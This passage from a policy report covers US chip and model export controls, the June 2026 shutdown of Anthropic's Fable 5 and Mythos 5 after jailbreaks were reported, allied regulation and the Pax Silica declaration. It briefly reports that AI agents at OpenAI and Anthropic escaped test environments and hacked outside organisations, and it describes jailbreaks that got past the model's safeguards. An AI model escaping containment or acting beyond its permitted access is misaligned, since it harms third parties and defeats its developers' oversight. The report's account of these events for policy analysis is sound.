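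The bill does not compensate anyone, although it would require a report on what further incentives allies might need. It could also repeat the mistake of 2023, because Chinese factories would know from a published deadline how long they have to stock up. The drafters saw this danger, but officials would have to explain what they were doing to prevent stockpiling only if the original 240 days were extended.

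The Dutch government considers the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report based on Politico's coverage. Germany has its own reason to object, since ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that existing European controls had no leakage. He may be right about the goods that Europe controls, but the American complaint is mostly about maintenance, which Europe has chosen not to control.

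Beijing also objected in July, when it denounced a move to add the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a good chance of becoming law.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes a version that gives allies 150 days and requires ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools, rather than banning servicing outright. An accompanying bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced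 chips. Passing it together with the MATCH Act would answer part of the allied complaint, because the United States would be restricting its own companies too. H200 sales could continue case by case.

The MATCH Act may not make it into this year's defence bill. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thinks it is too broad and needs changes first, which could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to stop the act. Even Gallego expects Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China, so a delay would give the Dutch time to negotiate, but it would also let Chinese factories buy more machines.

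## Can partners rely on American chips and models?

The main thing Washington can offer partners for turning down Chinese orders is access to American chips and models. Few other countries can supply either, which makes the offer both valuable and hard to trust. A president can promise not to cut a partner off, but no partner can make that president, or the next one, keep the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Two American decisions, in January 2025 and June 2026, made it much more concrete.

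### The ranking of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework. It set new controls on advanced chips and model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The framework sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy American chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. Each remaining country received a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. Small orders didn't count towards the quota, and data-centre companies that met American security standards could exceed it.

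India was in the quota group, and so were 17 of the 27 EU members, since TRT World's *EU criticises US restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025) lists only ten among the unrestricted allies. Poland and the three Baltic states, NATO members on Russia's border, had quotas, while Ireland, which is not in NATO, had none. Two EU commissioners objected the same day in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, calling the EU an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, together with Estonia and Lithuania, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

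Chips reach China through third countries, and the quotas were meant to limit how many could leak from any one of them. But no country ever had to stay within its quota. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind all of it and told officials not to enforce it.

India had gone from the second rank to no rank in four months, and Washington made both decisions alone. The Institute of South Asian Studies describes the closer cooperation that followed as an upgrade for India. It quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who presented the two countries' AI partnership as part of a collective rejection of "weaponised dependency".

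### Weaponised interdependence

Helberg meant dependence on China. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had used a similar phrase mainly about the United States. Their 2019 article in *International Security*, "Weaponized Interdependence", questioned the older view that trade restrains governments because both sides would lose if it ended. Networks such as international banking tend to grow around a few hubs, so some countries depend on the network far more than others. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the companies that run the hub and agencies able to give them orders.

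Farrell and Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for shutting others out of a network and "panopticon effect" for spying on what passes through it. The United States has done both through SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' money. In 2018, after President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks under American pressure, although European governments wanted to preserve the agreement.

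Frontier models are easier to cut off than chips. A chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a ban stops a partner from adding chips but leaves it the ones it has. Customers use the leading American models over the internet and lose access to one entirely when the company turns it off. Relying on these models could also expose partners to surveillance, the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and American authorities could demand some of it through the courts. A foreign ministry that used the model to look for flaws in its own software would have reason to worry about this.

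### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked most help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

Some testers had already found jailbreaks, or ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote on release day that his team had built one within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes make the model carry out several malicious steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak.

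Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to the company, at 1 p.m. Washington time they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. The formal order arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

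The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, with no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for Americans as well.

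On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune reported. In practice these were American organisations. That same day OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, at the government's request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The company had added a filter that in more than 99 percent of cases blocks the technique Amazon found, but it also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

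### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government and the company described the jailbreak very differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Officials called the export controls a last resort. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised that suspicion with it.

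Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including a Chinese one and some of Anthropic's own older and weaker ones, and all of them succeeded. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents.

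On this evidence, Amazon's finding doesn't seem to justify the order. The British finding was more worrying because it involved carrying out malicious steps, not just answering questions. It isn't clear whether the British finding influenced the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had relied on its own evaluation and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). The officials who issued the order had less than a day to judge Amazon's report and did not have Anthropic's later tests.

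### An export that never leaves the building

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China. The order nevertheless covered all non-US citizens except lawful US residents.

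It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. It could argue that distillation makes access almost as good as a copy. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. If existing law covered remote access, the bill would have little purpose.

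Partners should not count on American courts or agencies to protect them. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, and the first lawsuit came on 23 June, a week before the order ended. Four members of the US House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and the criteria for restoring access. Kessler told Congress that export-control letters can skip the usual review by other departments, including the State Department, which is the most likely to ask how a decision would affect allies.

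The government had good reasons to want a fast procedure. A hacker can use a jailbreak within hours, whereas the United States took more than eight years to apply the controls on surveillance tools it agreed to in 2013. No American law gave officials a direct way to recall a dangerous model. Allies would also benefit from a recall, because a criminal with a jailbroken model can attack a hospital in Leeds as easily as one in Ohio. In the House of Lords, one member saw "no sinister or hidden agenda" and pointed out that American companies had lost access too. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and open process.

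Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend. A jailbreak works for any user, so if the flaw made Fable 5 too dangerous for British hospitals, it was too dangerous for American ones as well. The order's wording also shut out the British testers and any foreign engineers at Anthropic who could have helped fix the problem. Officials could have recalled the model for everyone just as quickly, with the recall expiring after a few weeks unless they justified it. That would have given allies less to resent.

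### Brussels, London and Ottawa

The European Commission accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU had more reason to complain than most partners. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency. The agreement was with Anthropic, and the US government could override it within days.

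Britain asked for an exemption from the ban, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's institute had tested both models before release, yet even this unusually close technical cooperation did not protect British users.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said, but he thought countries would be wrong not to diversify afterwards (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). President Macron said France would not buy models that a company could switch off overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

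All three governments were talking about sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres and chips that a country controls itself. The order strengthened the case for their plans, which already existed. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI and cloud computing, earlier in June, and that Canada had published a national AI strategy the week before. A British minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion, with £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

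Europe would have to build a lot. The economist Clemens Fuest, head of Germany's ifo Institute, responded to the order by calling for more data centres, chip factories and power supply. The Commission's original gigafactory plan, announced in February 2025, was for four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is less than half the number Washington had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, although Europe's chips may be more powerful. They will also probably be American designs, so the gigafactories would protect Europe from losing access to a model but not from a ban on chip sales.

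### What India was promised

India raised the shutdown with American officials in Washington in late June. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said afterwards they had assured him that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reported the remark on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off.

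Washington could keep the promise while refusing to supply any new model. Krishnan's version, in The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, was that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", which leaves Washington to decide who is trusted. Helberg, speaking for the American side, mentioned only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models. Neither government has published a text. Axios reported after the order ended that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access when it saw fit.

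In early July India had regained access to Fable 5 but was still waiting for Mythos 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reports that the IT ministry had started testing critical software with other models, which Krishnan rated 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued that India should stop accepting "discretionary access" and ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least for published criteria. Published criteria might be more useful, since allied treatment had not helped Britain in June.

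### Build a fallback or gain leverage?

Partners can respond by depending less on the United States. Krishnan wants at least three or four trusted suppliers for each important technology (Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). A fallback can be weaker than the best American model, as long as it keeps hospitals and power grids running. The German Marshall Fund considers full European sovereignty unachievable and expects Europe to move sensitive government data to its own systems while businesses keep using American ones. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency said it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product.

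Chinese models may be the cheapest fallback for partners that lose access to American ones. Gupta reports that Indian companies are looking at GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can download and run on computers in India, where Washington could not switch them off. Companies that change models have to repeat tests and certification, so they might not return to American suppliers soon. An American order meant to protect security could therefore give Chinese developers customers in the countries that Washington wants in its coalition. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the order also undercut an American programme, begun in July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of chips, software and models.

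Partners could instead make the United States depend more on them, so that it would lose something by cutting them off. The British minister said her government aims to control "technologies that no one else can do without". The German Marshall Fund also sees partners' chokepoints as a reason for Washington to consult them, and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes.

The events of June 2026 weaken this view. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already had chokepoints, but the order covered their citizens like everyone else's. A Dutch threat to withhold lithography machines from factories that make American chips would not have been credible in an 18-day dispute, because carrying it out would have hurt ASML and taken months to affect the supply of AI. Officials also acted too quickly to give partners' leverage much thought. That leverage seems more likely to deter a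 long cut-off, because the State Department and American chip companies would have time to object.

A country with a chokepoint can reasonably combine the two approaches, keeping a modest fallback for emergencies and using its leverage in long disputes. India has no chokepoint, so it needs the fallback more. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, which gives the company a reason to lobby for Indian customers, but the Commerce Department has less reason to care about those sales. As in the repeated game, India has less reason to comply if its access is unreliable.

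American users probably did more than foreign governments to end the shutdown, though Anthropic's new filter gave Washington a reason to lift the order. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the order, partly because American security teams had also lost access to the models. That pressure may be weaker next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Once they can do that, Washington could cut off foreigners without disrupting access for Americans.

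## Can partners with different laws share safety rules?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, British officials had already tested it, but no British law would have let them delay the release. The EU had such a law but could not enforce it until August. American officials had no law for recalling a model, so they used an export control. Partners that want to share safety rules have to connect legal systems this different, preferably without every parliament having to pass the same act.

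### What each government requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

| | EU | United States | Japan | India |
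|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory for systemic-risk models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with official guidance | Voluntary |
| Security | Mandatory for the same models | Voluntary federally; California makes large developers publish their security plans | Voluntary guidelines | General cybersecurity law |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No general federal duty; usually 15 days in California | No AI-specific duty | 6 hours for cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems |
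| Highest fine for breaking frontier AI rules | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No general power; export controls in June 2026 | None | None specific to AI; can block apps on security grounds |

Most developers meet their EU duties through a voluntary Code of Practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not. The law firm BCLP explains that before selling a model in Europe, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on the risks it identified and what it did about them. The signatory must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two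 days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model's source code and order a company to withdraw the model. Alphabet could be fined more than €9 billion. But the office has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

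In the United States, federal officials test models by agreement with the companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that major developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. According to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), the presidential order of June 2026 added classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA).

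The industry accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six signatories have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

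California's law has applied since January 2026, mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so the developer of a medium-sized model could have duties under EU law but none under California's. California requires the developers it covers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

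Japan and India rely mostly on guidance. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes manuals on how to test models, and companies decide whether to use them. India's 2022 rule requiring companies to report incidents within six hours covers cyberattacks in general, so a company whose model gave a customer dangerous instructions would not have to report it. India banned TikTok under a power to block online services for security reasons, and could presumably use the same power against a chatbot.

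### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would bring American law closer to the EU's. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally.

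Partners shouldn't plan around any of the pending US AI bills yet. Committees passed 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

### Brussels investigates two American companies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. The EU AI Office asked both companies for information in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

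Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the power to act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's exclusion for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could answer that a company that fails to control its tests has also failed to assess risk, which the Act does require. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's signatories accept that risk management includes development before release, which supports this reading. But the Code is voluntary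 and can't widen the Act it is meant to implement.

If the doubters are right, European officials can impose large fines later but have no authority over the stage at which these agents escaped, and would depend on American officials to supervise it. The SAFE AI Act would cover that stage, so it might do more for European safety than another European rule.

A fine is unlikely to be imposed quickly. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and fined it €120 million two years later. That same month, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. A large fine on an American AI developer could provoke a stronger US response, which is one reason for the two sides to agree beforehand on whose tests they will accept.

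### One model with a missing document

Suppose CAISI tests a new American model and finds that it gives little useful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer wants to sell it everywhere but has not written the Model Report that the EU expects.

Under identical rules, every partner would require the report or none would. If the partners chose the European rule, the developer couldn't release the model in the United States until it had written the report. If they chose the American one, Europeans would get the model immediately but lose the report. Companies would like a single set of rules, but Congress would first have to create a duty it has so far declined to create. The partners would also have to amend their laws together as models changed, and they might still apply the same wording differently, as they did with the controls on surveillance tools.

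With mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rules and accepts the other's approval in place of its own. The model could then go on sale in Europe without the report. But CAISI doesn't approve models, so Europe would have no American decision to recognise. CAISI's tests also cover less. The EU wants developers to consider loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and hacking.

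Partial recognition looks more practical, and European law may already allow it. *Article 55* lets developers that don't follow the Code show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission could accept CAISI's results as evidence on hacking and biological weapons and ask the developer to supply only the rest. But the Commission would need to see how CAISI ran the tests, and a score on a classified NSA benchmark means little to a regulator who can't see the questions.

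Recognition would also favor American developers. They would save work in Europe, while a European developer such as Mistral would gain little, because the US federal government requires no tests that a European result could replace. The EU would in effect be making a concession, so it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as notice and a hearing before Washington cuts off a model again.

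The partners could instead agree on a common minimum and let each government add to it. The minimum might be tests for help with hacking and biological weapons, plus a promise to tell one another about serious incidents. The developer could then sell its model in the United States, Japan and India, while European customers waited for it to write the report. This suits the European Commission, which says its legislation is not up for negotiation, and the Indian government, which doesn't want a general AI law. However, companies would still face several sets of rules. Governments may also choose a minimum that every large developer already meets, in which case the agreement wouldn't change what those developers do.

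### How regulators learned to trust each other's tests

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors. The part on electrical safety never worked in practice. The part on medicine factories succeeded only after officials from each side had examined the other's inspectorates, one country at a time. American regulators had accepted the inspectors of every EU member by July 2019, 21 years after the signing.

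Regulators' trust in a partner's safety checks can also shrink. European aviation officials normally rely heavily on American certification of American aircraft. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Europeans did their own review and let the plane fly again two months after the Americans did.

AI regulators would start from a weaker position than inspectors of factories and aircraft, who have mature technical standards. Model testers are still working out how to measure dangerous abilities, and a company may replace a model within months. According to the German Marshall Fund, the United States and the European Union have promised to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity as part of their trade framework. That agreement might give them useful practice, but security rules for connected products are much more settled than tests of frontier models.

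### The network of institutes

Governments have been developing common tests through a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten original members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

In the first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested two models in ten languages. It found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that people needed to check the grades AI models gave to the answers. A third tested agents, including whether they leaked private data or helped with fraud.

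These results are modest, but mutual recognition depends on them. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, neither government has much reason to accept the other's certificate. The exercises used models that were already public, so they don't show that ten governments could agree in a few weeks on whether to release a dangerous one. The British and American institutes came closer to that situation in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, using access the companies gave voluntarily.

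In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had earlier that year. The new name describes the work fairly well, since the members compare methods and have not agreed on how much risk is too much. The change probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. Christoph reports that members are working on shared documentation standards, which could eventually help with the missing report.

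India announced its own institute in January 2025 but was not a member of the network when the name changed. The second exercise covered ten languages, including Telugu, which more than 80 million Indians speak. Indian testers could contribute, and membership wouldn't require India to pass a law or take a side on China.

### A questionnaire and a treaty

The G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes Japan and the United States but not India, chose a voluntary approach. In 2023 its members agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The questions cover topics such as risk assessment, security, incident handling and the labelling of AI-generated content.

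Twenty organisations published answers to the OECD's questionnaire in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. Governments don't have to ratify anything. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, and companies face no penalty for declining to take part. Still, the questionnaire could serve as the common core of a safety report. The developer in the example would fill it in once for all the partners and add a section for the EU.

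The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took the opposite approach and wrote a binding treaty. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, and give people a way to challenge serious violations. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States signed, but India did not. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and no signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025.

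The treaty leaves a lot of room for disagreement. A government can apply the treaty's rules to private companies or address their risks through other measures, an option the United States wanted during the negotiations. The treaty also exempts national security. A country could therefore ratify the treaty and do little about frontier developers.

### Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and their successor

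Transatlantic data transfers best show what happens when partners recognise each other's rules and then find they disagree about rights. EU law has long restricted sending personal data to countries that protect it poorly, and the United States has no general federal privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission accepted a compromise called Safe Harbor. It allowed American companies to receive Europeans' data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the US government could punish those that broke the promise.

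In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from internet companies. The Austrian law student Max Schrems complained that Facebook was exposing his data to those agencies. In October 2015 the EU's top court struck down Safe Harbor. It held that American protection of personal data had to be "essentially equivalent" to Europe's, and that general access to people's communications violated the essence of their right to privacy. Europeans also had no way to challenge the surveillance in court.

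Nine months later the two governments replaced it with Privacy Shield, which had an ombudsperson in the US State Department to hear complaints. The court struck that down in July 2020. It found that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson lacked independence and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

The third arrangement took three years. President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and created a review court whose decisions bind them. The Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged it, lost in the EU's lower court in September 2025 and appealed. By then President Trump had removed the Democratic members of the American board that oversees surveillance, leaving it without enough members to act. The framework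 also rests largely on an executive order, which a president can withdraw.

Governments rebuilt the arrangement each time because thousands of companies, many of them small, used it to transfer data for payrolls, cloud storage and advertising. Stopping those transfers would have hurt both economies. Between arrangements, companies relied on standard contracts approved by the Commission, which the court had allowed to stand with conditions. The contracts reduced the disruption from the rulings but did not protect every company. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers made under them.

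Data has crossed the Atlantic for a quarter of a century despite a real conflict of values, which gives some reason for optimism. But the EU's negotiators have twice accepted American promises that its judges then found inadequate. The same judges would review a recognition agreement on AI if it touched fundamental rights, and the Commission could not promise Washington how they would rule.

### Is technical safety easier to share than rights?

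Two laboratories can repeat a test of whether a model writes working attack code, and the correct score does not depend on any country's constitution. Judging whether a model discriminates or manipulates voters depends much more on what a society considers fair, which is a further reason to leave bias out of the shared rules. It is easier to start with tests for hacking and biological weapons, where American testing and European duties already overlap.

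A test can measure how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but officials still have to judge how much help is too much and whether the model's value to medical researchers justifies the danger. An Indian ministry eager to spread AI and a European regulator bound by the precautionary principle could reach different decisions from the same result. With shared measurements, they could at least avoid arguing about the facts as well.

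Secrecy may be the larger obstacle. The details most useful to another regulator, such as a working jailbreak, are also the most useful to an attacker, and companies won't want them to leak to competitors. The data agreements repeatedly failed because of the intelligence agencies, while the rules for companies changed fairly little from one version to the next. The NSA, which now runs benchmarks for frontier models, both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. A European government that sent it a newly discovered flaw would want to know whether the agency would help fix the flaw or keep it for its own use.

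## What does Pax Silica bind its members to?

The United States, the EU, India and Japan have very different AI laws, but all four have signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It covers most of what AI depends on, from mineral refining and electricity to chips, data centres and frontier models.

### Who joined, and when

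Accounts differ even on which governments founded Pax Silica. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* dates the signing to 11 December and counts nine founding members, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), which announces a talk by Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, dates the signing to 12 December and names only six governments that signed with the United States. The shortest list is probably right. Science|Business reported a month before India joined that the Dutch had not signed, so the longer lists may include governments that attended the summit without signing.

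| Date | New parties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | 7 |
| By the end of January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
| By the end of May 2026 | Finland, Greece, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 15 |
| Late June 2026 | European Commission (for the EU), Germany, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and one other | 24 |
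| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Sources differ on how many parties joined in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted nine, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department listed ten. Greece may account for the difference. Howell's *Pax Silica* (2026) already listed it as a member in May, while Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) had it joining in June. Either way, the total comes to the 24 that Helberg announced. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* gives 25 after Italy's entry.

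Four of the five governments that a denial regime needs are now members. The fifth, Taiwan, had only guest status at the start, according to Elcano.

The Commission signed the declaration on 25 June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still switched off because of an American order. French critics had called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission argued the opposite, presenting international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty" (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Both sides could accept the signature partly because the declaration requires so little.

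### The founding declaration, clause by clause

Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues proposed three tests for international commitments in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require or forbid. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. An agreement can score high on one test and low on the others.

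The table goes through the main clauses of the *Pax Silica Declaration*.

| Subject | What the signatories say | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, infrastructure and incentives | They "declare our shared vision" | Who pays for what |
| Eight layers of technology, from energy to frontier models | They "encourage efforts to partner" | Which projects |
| AI developers and vendors | They "support the promotion of" a trusted ecosystem | Which companies count as trusted |
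| Access to AI technology | They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | Who is trusted, and when access may end |
| Dumping and overcapacity | They intend "complementary actions as appropriate" | Which actions |
| Sensitive technologies | They "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" | Which technologies, and how strict the policies should be |
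| Cables, networks and data centres | They "seek to build and deploy" trusted ones | Which suppliers to avoid |

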